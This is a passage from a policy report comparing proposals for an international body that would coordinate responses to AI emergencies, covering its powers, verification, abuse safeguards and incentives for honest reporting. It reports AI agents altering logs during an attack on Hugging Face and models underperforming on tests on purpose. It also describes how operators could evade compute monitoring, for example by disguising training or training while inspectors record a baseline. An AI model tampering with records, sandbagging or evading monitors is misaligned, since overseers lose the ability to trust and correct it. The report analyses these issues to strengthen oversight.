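The idea for the registry comes from industrial risk registers, which list known hazards, the likelihood of each and the planned response. The registry need not be legally binding, but some of the incentives Mengesha suggests would require a law. Participants might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act once events crossed their own threshold. Participants with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise thresholds that limit their freedom later, so without such incentives the registry would probably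 fill up with vague plans.

Mengesha also leaves open whether the public authority would be national or international. An international registry would be harder to run, because governments would have to trust whoever kept the plans. An attacker who obtained the full set could see which companies and countries were likely to react slowly.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), expects little progress on binding rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. It proposes that governments draft the treaties beforehand. They would agree on each treaty's scope, main duties and, in general terms, enforcement, but leave the hardest questions about sovereignty and sharing costs for later. The text would be modular, so governments could use different parts for a financial crash caused by AI and a biological attack planned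 with AI.

Proponents of drafting an AI agreement before a crisis cite the phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, as a precedent. A US-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example is encouraging, but that draft amended an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Governments have no treaty on catastrophic AI risk to amend, so they would have more work left to do after a crisis began.

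Wilkinson and colleagues propose expanding the role of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, instead of creating a new organisation. The institutes would receive formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. Their international network would host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes. Allies could set up such a team fairly quickly, but it would probably exclude China.

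The case for preparing early comes from interviews and three past crises: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, and COVID-19. The crash led to a new coordinating body, the Financial Stability Board, and stricter rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues credit four conditions for this:

- the harm hit the major powers alike
- capable institutions already existed
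- people agreed on what had gone wrong
- authority was concentrated in a few hands

COVID-19 met few of these conditions and, in their view, produced little lasting machinery for similar threats.

Three cases are too few to show which of the conditions mattered most. An AI disaster could also easily fail to meet them, especially if governments could not agree on whom to blame, as in the RAND exercises. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best". Its main weakness is that the first crisis could be the catastrophe, although a draft treaty would be just as useful after a frightening near miss.

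### A platform inside the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes the design closest to the International Health Regulations (IHR). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The design is a global platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built around the UN's existing Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It would borrow scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel, standards from civil aviation, peer review from nuclear safety and emergency response from the IHR.

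Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share relevant information, including how they develop models and use computing power. A monitoring network would exchange information across borders about new capabilities and safety incidents. Technical experts would discuss routine matters, specialist organisations would handle risks to a single sector, and senior officials or heads of government would take up the most serious cases.

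Under the proposal, countries would act together in an emergency to suspend dangerous research, stop a model's deployment or freeze funds. The proposal cites the International Health Regulations (IHR) Emergency Committee as its precedent, but that committee only gives advice, which makes it a poor precedent for stopping research, though a good one for getting expert advice quickly. The proposal sets no reporting deadlines or danger thresholds and leaves open who would order a suspension.

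These gaps make the platform's authority hard to judge. Binding duties would come gradually, through international conventions. These could include a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols, as the UN's climate treaty does. Scholefield and colleagues cite two legal researchers, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who recommend listing the planned protocols in the original treaty, with timelines for negotiating them. Otherwise the convention might stay too broad to be very useful.

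The best argument for using the UN is its broad membership. According to the World Internet Conference, only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all seven major recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none. Most of those 118 are developing countries. The platform would provide training, technology sharing and new funds for poorer countries, and possibly debt relief for those that met agreed targets. But the proposal ties the debt relief to building up technology, so, unlike the meningitis vaccine scheme, it would give governments no extra reason to disclose an incident.

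### Certifying countries instead of companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier helped to write a proposal with a much clearer penalty. Trager and colleagues, a group of 12 that included two Microsoft employees, would create an International AI Organization to judge whether countries regulate civilian AI properly. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation develops minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies.
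2. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Participating countries refuse imports of products if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
4. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

A carmaker that designed its engines with a model from an uncertified country could not sell those cars in any participating country, even if the carmaker's own government had a certificate. It would probably switch to another model, and the uncertified country's AI companies would have a strong reason to ask their government for better regulation.

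The design copies the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. The United States, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on public "black" and "grey" lists.

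Most reports would go from companies to their own regulators. Before using more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model, a developer would have to describe the training method, the data and the hardware. The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them and report customers who were training frontier models. Governments would then show the international organisation that their regulation worked. Small or poor countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

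Leaving inspections to national regulators also protects commercial secrets. Trager and colleagues worry that governments could use an international inspectorate to learn how a rival's best models work, and cite research suggesting that something similar happened with nuclear technology at the IAEA. But this arrangement requires countries to trust each other's regulators more. The organisation could find that a country had good laws and competent staff and still not know about a dangerous model in one of that country's laboratories.

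Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that punishment would be automatic and governments would have to coordinate to prevent it. The arrangement could break down if one or two large markets left.

The restrictions would also be difficult to apply to software, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot easily tell which AI model helped design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve. The threat of losing certification could put pressure on a government that neglected its rules for months, but it would do little during a three-day attack. Aviation addresses this with separate rules for auditing a country's oversight and for reporting crashes, and an AI regime based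 on certification would probably need both.

### Audits, a cap and the power to stop

Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals and then propose their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would directly regulate models above a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power they used.

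If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, development would have to pause. The paper's summary gives the international network of institutes authority to order the pause, but its detailed provisions inconsistently make each government responsible. The second version is easier for governments to accept but much weaker, because a government that disliked the network's finding could ignore it, as governments have ignored WHO's advice on travel.

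The British and American institutes' joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 are a small precedent. But those two governments are allies and the companies cooperated, while the treaty would need both the United States and China. Each institute might be able to examine only its own country's models, in which case each government would have to accept the other's word about its most advanced systems. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and that trust would be hardest to establish for them.

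The audits might also miss dangers. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a request can alter the results, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Developers might therefore have to supply a safety case, similar to Ortega's national security case, to show that the risk stays below a set level. The US nuclear regulator sets a comparable level for reactors, at less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model with any confidence.

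Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm from AI, and let the public report it, mainly to build evidence and political support for a treaty. They do not include incident reports in the treaty's provisions.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) would give an international body the most power. Miotti works for Control AI, which campaigns for limits on AI, and Conjecture, an AI company. The proposal, written with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit in mind, calls for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that surpasses human performance. MAGIC is inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, but it would be a closed site with an isolated network and security clearances.

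MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Companies working below that cap but above a lower danger threshold would first have to show that their systems were safe. Everyone else could carry on as before. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 100 times the cap, so the cap would effectively end private frontier development.

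MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti calls a "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would hold regular drills to measure how long this takes. The drills are a good idea whatever one thinks of the cap, and any of the weaker designs could include them.

Miotti's case rests mostly on flaws in companies' own safety policies. These policies let a company keep building more powerful models until someone shows that they are dangerous, and let it abandon its promises if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. Miotti argues that for a risk of human extinction, proof of danger would come too late, so the developer should have to prove safety first.

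This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but it does not show that a single world laboratory would be safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and a co-author accepted in an earlier version that developers cannot yet prove they understand how their systems reach conclusions. MAGIC's researchers would have the same problem. Putting the most capable models in one place would also give thieves a single target and leave no independent laboratory able to check the work. Scholefield and colleagues would apply their treaty's rules to an international laboratory too. A cap on training would also leave existing models in place, and the worm built in Toronto used fairly small models.

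### How the six designs compare

The table runs from the least authority to the most, although the UN platform would rank higher if it really could suspend research.

| Design | What it copies | Who would join | What they would report | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of crisis plans (Mengesha) | Industrial risk registers | AI and cloud companies, infrastructure operators, government agencies | Their plans for set scenarios | Changes to plans that conflict |
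| Ready-made treaties and crisis mandates (Wilkinson and colleagues) | The Kigali Amendment and cyber response teams | Allied safety institutes first, other governments later | Threats that cross an agreed red line | Expert teams respond, and governments adopt the prepared text |
| UN platform (World Internet Conference) | The IHR, the UN climate panel, aviation and nuclear safety | All UN members | Risk assessments, new capabilities and incidents | Talks at a suitable level, or a joint suspension |
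| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | The aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies | Countries that meet the standards | Planned training runs and chips, to national regulators | Companies lose licences, or countries lose trade |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits in nuclear power and other dangerous industries | States, including the United States and China | Computing use and evidence from audits | Governments pause a model's development |
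| MAGIC (Miotti) | CERN | States that sign | Evidence of safety, before development | Officials halt development or withdraw a model |

A body that only received urgent notices and passed them on would need far less power than the last three designs provide. It would still need a binding duty to report and a deadline, which the first two do not provide in normal times. The UN platform is the natural place for such a duty, but the proposal for it does not include one. Governments could also combine the designs. For example, they could set up a registry and give safety institutes crisis mandates without a treaty, then later add a notification rule that uses the same contacts.

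### Where the designers agree and disagree

All six proposals are based on the view that companies cannot manage these risks alone, and most would give technical experts in public bodies a larger role. The three strongest use training compute to decide which models need attention. Trager et al. and Scholefield et al. regard trade as one of the best incentives for joining, and both cite the review of treaties by Hoffman et al. in support.

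Proposals differ on whether the body needs a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that governments and private groups have created influential organisations without one, including ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares four kinds of organisation and favours an intergovernmental one that includes experts and civil society. Scholefield and colleagues review work by other researchers who consider any new treaty or institution unrealistic for now and would rather strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and UN agencies. A body without a treaty could start work sooner, but it would have trouble obtaining information that a government wanted to withhold.

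Control of the body is probably the hardest disagreement to settle. The World Internet Conference sees the concentration of decisions in a few rich countries as part of the problem, and wants developing countries to have real influence. Trager and colleagues also want countries without frontier companies on the board, but they suggest giving the most advanced AI countries more influence, much as the IAEA reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Extra influence might persuade the United States and China to join and stay, but it would also give these two governments, which would have the most to report, the most influence over the reporting rules.

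## What powers would such a body need?

A body that coordinates responses to AI emergencies would need at least the right to use unofficial sources, demand answers by a deadline and warn other countries without the reporting government's consent. The right to investigate on site would help a lot, but governments would resist it and much of the technology isn't ready. The power to shut down a service would help mainly when a dangerous model runs on rented servers, and it would be the easiest to abuse.

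### Nine powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Failure it addresses | What governments or companies give up | Who has a similar power now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Officials don't know whom to tell | Very little | WHO, the IAEA and the EU's AI Office |
| Use unofficial sources | A government or company stays silent | Control over when the news comes out | WHO |
| Demand answers by a deadline | The first report is vague | Some commercial and police secrets | WHO, from governments; the European Commission, from AI companies |
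| Publish over a state's objection | Other countries get no warning | Control over damaging information | WHO, under certain conditions |
| Investigate on site | The official account is false or incomplete | Access to secret sites and equipment | OPCW for chemicals, the IAEA for nuclear material |
| Declare an emergency | Everyone waits for someone else to act | The option of calling it a domestic matter | WHO's Director-General |
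| Recommend measures | Countries respond in conflicting ways | Some political freedom, but no legal freedom | WHO |
| Order measures | A government or company refuses to act | The final say over companies on its territory | The UN Security Council; the European Commission, within the EU market |
| Penalise refusal | Ignoring the body costs nothing | Money, trade or voting rights | The Security Council, the European Commission and OPCW's members |

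No worldwide body holds any of these powers specifically over AI. The Security Council could treat an AI emergency as a threat to peace, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be involved, can each veto its decisions.

The right to use unofficial sources would require little from governments and would already have helped in 2026. When Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it, a coordination body with this right could have asked the governments of the leading AI countries whether any of their companies recognised the attacker. Employees are another possible source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes among the few checks that are nearly ready to use, although such programmes fail if everyone who knows about a violation stays loyal.

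To have the power to demand answers, the body would need national laws that make developers reply and preserve their logs. The replies might reveal how a model works or how police traced a thief, so the body should ask only for what other countries need to protect themselves. Its public warnings should also leave out unfixed software flaws.

Governments have resisted on-site investigation more than almost anything else in arms control. Soviet objections to inspectors held up agreements during the Cold War, and the deals of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). In the 1963 test-ban talks, the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were enough. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.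 The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspectors. On AI, Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods.

Even governments that accept inspections may hesitate to request one, as the chemical treaty's unused surprise inspections suggest. According to Uppsala University (2026), states have tended not to request them when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The university proposes sending inspectors automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing use in a country, so that no government has to make the accusation. This is a good way to address governments' reluctance, but whoever sets the trigger would gain a lot of influence, and a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent sites.

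Letting the body declare an emergency and recommend measures would place little legal burden on governments, since they could ignore both. Penalties would come too late to affect the first few days of an emergency, but the threat of a penalty might make a government answer the body's messages.

### What investigators could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a company's or government's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. Investigators could use a developer's logs, tests of the model, visits to data centres and records of computing use.

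Logs are usually the best evidence after an incident, but the developer could alter them, and OpenAI's agents did alter some during the attack on Hugging Face. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would monitor every cable into and out of a data centre. For each piece of traffic, the device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If the inspectors later asked for a record, the operator would have to produce data that matched its hash.

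If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand and inspectors check 3,200 records at random, they have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of catching at least one false record. After a theft, the same records might help show when the weights left the building. Nobody has built the device, though its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not detect someone who carried the weights out on a disk, so the building would still need guards and cameras.

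Tests can show what a model is able to do, but its owner will worry that the testers might copy it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks without exposing either side's secrets. The owner might also submit a safer model than the one it actually uses. A cryptographic proof that each answer came from a particular model would prevent that, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes advances towards one.

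Test results may still not show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Failing is also less reassuring now that some models underperform on purpose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI testing with nuclear inspection, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards.

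Data centres are easier to inspect than models because chips are physical objects. Inspectors could install cameras and jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates this kind of joint monitoring as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet inspectors monitored missiles in a similar way.

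Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can find a hidden data centre. Satellite images reliably reveal sites with about 10,000 or more chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, mostly because their cooling equipment is large. In one test, an image-classification program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred of these chips fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if someone were trying to hide it.

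Records of who owns the chips help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded question from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves the chip is close to the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cautions that such checks only detect violations, and someone else has to act on them.

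Investigators could start finding out what known chips are doing by checking cloud companies' billing records, which already show who rented how many chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. But Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since tested a related method against five ways of disguising forbidden training. A sensor clipped around a chip's power supply detected all 188 disguised episodes, typically within three seconds.

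The sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate sensors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors record what normal work looks like, the sensor may later miss such training without any sign that something is wrong.

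Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Physical inspections, cloud records and the suspension of cloud accounts are available now. A strict treaty would rely most on meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and remote off-switches, but these still need research. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that determined states will be able to defeat the technical checks until researchers make much more progress.

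Most of this research is about catching a government that secretly trains a large model. After an incident, investigators would more often need to know who copied a model, where the copies are running and what the developer knew. Chip meters would help little with those questions, while ordinary logs and staff interviews would help more. A reporting body could therefore begin useful work before the most advanced tools are ready.

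### The first 72 hours after a theft

Suppose a developer in country A confirms that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. The thieves have sold copies to two criminal groups. One group, in country B, runs the model on rented cloud servers and uses it to attack hospitals. The other, in country C, runs it on its own machines and uses it to attack a water company. All three countries have joined a treaty that requires governments to report such a theft within 24 hours.

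The table covers three possible bodies: a mailbox that only forwards notices, a coordinator with powers like the WHO's, and a third body that can also order cloud companies to suspend a service.

| Hour | What happens | Mailbox | Coordinator | Body that can give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hospitals in B lose access to patient records | Nothing, because B sees an ordinary crime | Reads the news and asks B for details | Same as the coordinator |
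| 20 | A reports the theft | Forwards the notice | Asks A how to recognise the model, and asks members about recent attacks | Also orders cloud companies to preserve their records |
| 32 | The water company in C is attacked | Waits for C to report it | Compares the attacks and warns members that they are linked | Same as the coordinator |
| 44 | A cloud company in B finds the rented servers | Nothing | Declares an emergency and recommends suspending the accounts | Orders the suspension |
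| 60 | The first group moves its copy to a host outside the treaty | Forwards a notice if a government sends one | Asks that host's government for help | Can only ask, like the coordinator |
| 72 | The group in C is still attacking | Nothing | Shares defensive advice with hospitals and utilities | Same as the coordinator |

The mailbox is better than nothing, because by hour 20 every member knows that the weights are gone, and a capable cybersecurity agency in B might connect the theft to the hospital attack. But if A hides the theft, the mailbox has nothing to forward. The mailbox would work better if the officials using it already knew one another. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposes regular contact between technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff from the two countries, including reviews after incidents.

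The coordinator helps mainly by connecting two attacks that each looked like a local crime, so that hospitals and water companies elsewhere learn what to defend against. At hour 44, the coordinator can only recommend that the cloud company act. The power to give orders would add almost nothing if the company agrees, but if it insists on waiting for a court, the attack on the hospitals might continue for days.

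An order would end that delay and be easy to carry out, since cloud companies routinely suspend accounts. But Ansari points out that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries and that privately owned machines are out of reach. The cloud company also has to identify the right account. Its billing records show who rented which chips but not which model the chips are running, and some newer chips encrypt their work so that even the hardware's owner can't see it. Satellites wouldn't help, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than a detectable data centre holds.

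None of the three versions of the body could recover the model weights. In this case, letting the body coordinate a response, rather than only receive reports, helps more than also letting it give orders, although the power to give orders would be more valuable if the cloud company were less cooperative. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing shutdown procedures and ways to distribute software fixes before a crisis, which would help under all three versions.

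### If the body abuses its power

A body with the power to suspend services might suspend the wrong ones. A mistaken order could cut a clinic off from the AI it uses to read scans. To get a rival's best model switched off, a government might falsely report that it was out of control. The few countries and companies that can supply expert staff might also steer the body's decisions in their own favour.

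The more the body controls, the more serious this danger becomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty whose Executive Council could disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them. The chips would have to stay off if the available checks could not rule out forbidden work. That makes sense to people who think the alternative could be human extinction, but it would give a council of foreign governments power over equipment that hospitals and banks may depend on. Ansari expects many governments to reject any central power to disable chips, because whoever held it would have enormous leverage over other countries.

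The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate. The body might be allowed to suspend only named accounts that are running stolen weights or a system nobody can stop, with no say over research, prices or what models are allowed to discuss. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions for their emergency powers and keep those powers under democratic control. An international body could follow the same rule.

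Emergency orders should also expire quickly. WHO's temporary recommendations last up to three months, far too long for a binding order to shut down a service. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless members renewed it, its supporters would have to prove their case again, with better evidence than they had on the first day.

Voting rules are harder to design. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement, which would stop one government from acting alone. But in an emergency some governments will not answer in time. Suppose nine governments vote on a justified order that all of them support, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the deadline. The order passes 39% of the time if all nine must approve it (0.9<sup>9</sup>), and 99% of the time if six approvals are enough.

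Requiring six of nine votes would also keep the accused country from blocking the order alone. It would not protect that country from six hostile neighbours, so the treaty might require votes from more than one political bloc, though that would bring back some of the risk of deadlock. A reasonable compromise would let the head of the body issue the first 72-hour order and require a vote to renew it.

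Outside review would come afterwards. Independent judges or experts could examine the evidence within a week or two, publish as much of their reasoning as security allows and award compensation for mistakes. The US order that took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline in June 2026 gave no details of the danger, which made it hard for the company or anyone else to challenge. Even a secret annex giving reviewers those details would have been an improvement.

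These safeguards are meant to keep the body from doing too much, but it could also act too slowly. In 2014 WHO hesitated to declare an Ebola emergency, partly for fear of angering governments. Requiring the body to decide by fixed deadlines and to publish its reasons, whether it issues or refuses an order, would make hesitation more visible.

### Staff, money and time

A coordinator could be small. Keeping one desk open at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and one person works perhaps 35. Three desks, one for technical analysis, one for governments and one for AI and cloud companies, would need a minimum of about 15 people, plus cover for holidays and illness. The coordinator would also need on-call specialists in cyberattacks, biological weapons and the behaviour of AI models.

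An inspectorate would cost far more, because inspectors have to travel, protect the information they see and return often enough to notice changes. Governments would struggle to hire inspectors, since AI companies want the same skills and usually pay much better. National AI safety institutes could lend staff, and so could companies, if the body kept borrowed company staff off cases involving their employer or its competitors.

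The body's funding source affects its independence. WHO's reliance on earmarked donations shows how a few donors can shape an organisation's work. A fee on frontier developers would be easy to justify, but it would make the body depend on companies it might have to investigate. The safest arrangement is probably compulsory dues from governments, plus a reserve fund that the body can draw on from the first day of an emergency.

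Research on verification also needs money, and some of it will take years to produce usable results. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip measures would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If development had begun in 2026, the measures would be in general use between about 2031 and 2034. A cheaper project could start sooner. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes fitting monitoring devices to existing data centres and having each side rerun samples of the declared work on computers it trusts. Researchers from China and the West have begun to discuss the options together, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for joint research on methods that both countries could trust.

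*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates what cheaper monitoring could be worth if two rivals agreed to pause frontier development. In its model, a country keeps to the pause only as long as it would have time to respond if the other cheated secretly, and monitoring costs less than the pause is worth. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would catch up faster the later it began. In the paper's main example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it began two years later. The pause stops being worth its monitoring costs once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

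If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth starting. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so the exact months mean little. A duty to report incidents should need less monitoring than a pause, because breaking it doesn't give a country a lead in AI development.

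## Would governments and companies report honestly?

Governments and companies would probably report most events that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, and hide some of the others. Confidential channels, legal protection and practical help can make honest reporting easier, but they would do less to encourage disclosure of secrets that give a country a military or technical advantage.

### What silence has to cost

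Suppose a government learns of a dangerous event and has to decide whether to report it. Reporting costs it R, perhaps in lost trade, and brings help worth H. If it hides the event, it loses L if anyone finds out, which happens with probability p, and it suffers extra damage D because the response starts late. It reports when:

R − H < pL + D

With R = 10, H = 2, L = 12 and D = 1, the government loses 8 on balance if it reports and 12p + 1 on average if it hides. It therefore reports only if p is above 7/12, or about 58%. The numbers are illustrative, but they are useful for comparing remedies.

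| Change | Calculation | Reports if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10 − 2 − 1) ÷ 12 | 58% |
| More help (H rises from 2 to 5) | (10 − 5 − 1) ÷ 12 | 33% |
| Cheaper reporting (R falls from 10 to 7) | (7 − 2 − 1) ÷ 12 | 33% |
| Heavier penalty (L rises from 12 to 15) | (10 − 2 − 1) ÷ 15 | 47% |
| Double penalty (L rises from 12 to 24) | (10 − 2 − 1) ÷ 24 | 29% |

Adding three points of help encourages reporting more than adding three points of penalty, because the help is certain and the penalty depends on someone finding out. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, L would have to exceed 70 before this government reported.

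The model treats a government as one person who knows all five numbers. In practice, officials are often unsure how serious an event is, and a report that benefits the country may end the career of whoever sends it. Officials can also send a late or vague notice, or avoid the decision by not looking for problems.

The model also doesn't account for future dealings. Chong He's *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (2023) found that a government is more willing to report truthfully if it expects to face the same choice repeatedly.

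Other countries also draw conclusions when a country reports nothing. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) include this in a fuller model in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, where some sanctions encourage reporting. If trading partners already restrict a country because they suspect an undetected outbreak, it loses less by admitting to one. Better tests may not increase disclosure in the model, because a truthful report then reduces trade more.

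### What each side stands to lose

| Term | For an AI company | For its government |
|---|---|---|
| R, cost of reporting | Lawsuits, worried investors, rivals who learn of its progress | A lost technical lead, exposed military work, foreign bans on its AI products |
| H, help | Advice on containment, and leniency if the law offers it | Help in tracing a thief, and notices from others in return |
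| L, loss if found out | Fines, larger damages, lost customers | Lost trust, and possibly retaliation |
| p, chance of discovery | High if it has an outside victim, low for a test result | Depends on leaks, victims and foreign intelligence |
| D, damage from delay | The same failure happens again | Attacks spread at home |

D includes only the damage that the reporter suffers. If a stolen model is attacking hospitals abroad, the developer's government may count little of that harm when it decides whether to report it.

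Fear of legal liability can affect how a company investigates an incident as well as what it reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how cyber insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to call in lawyers instead of safety engineers, and companies then suppress forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. If AI companies do the same, a regulator may receive a report on time but learn little from it, because the company deliberately limited its investigation.

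Concern for their reputation can make companies more or less willing to report risks. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to reassure investors about their businesses and governments about their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI nonetheless announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. A company may benefit from such a warning because it also advertises how capable the model is.

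A company with a valuable lead has a particular reason to keep a dangerous discovery to itself, because rivals respond to signs of progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts how OpenAI began a targeted effort on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Governments similarly fear foreign restrictions. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS. Some guests would have stayed away because of the disease whatever the government said, so the figure overstates the loss caused by reporting. For AI, the equivalent loss would come if other countries blocked a nation's models after it admitted that one was out of control.

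### When a government keeps a company's secret

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google confidentially told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not broken the encryption. The government kept their report from the public for months. It asked the companies to pause the work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

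In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) writes that researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and promptly told the US government. The companies reported the weaknesses even though outsiders probably wouldn't have found out if they had stayed silent. However, reporting confidentially did them little harm, and the weaknesses also endangered the companies, which are now hurrying to move their own systems to newer encryption by the middle of 2027.

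The government's incentives were more mixed. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so an unknown weakness could be useful to it. The NSA still publicly urged a faster move to safer encryption on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. The joint statement mentions no report to any other government, although banks and hospitals everywhere use the same cryptography.

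VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the US government knows about some dangers that no foreign government has heard of.

Other countries will be notified of a serious event only if both the company and its government are willing to report it. Suppose companies report 80% of serious events to their governments, and governments pass on half of those reports. Other countries then hear about 40% of serious events. Even if governments passed on 80% of the reports, other countries would not hear about 36% of serious events. A coordination body could reduce this loss by letting companies send it a copy of their reports, but a government could forbid that on security grounds.

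### Confidential channels

A confidential report does a company less harm because rivals and customers don't see it. Ding examines this by modeling two competing AI developers. One has verified evidence that its AI model is dangerous and may publish a warning. The warning helps defenders prepare, but the rival may also infer from it that the first developer is ahead, and speed up. Advanced developers lose the most when this happens, so they keep quiet more often.

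| Ding's illustrative results | Public warnings only | Public warnings, larger reward | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other developers that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
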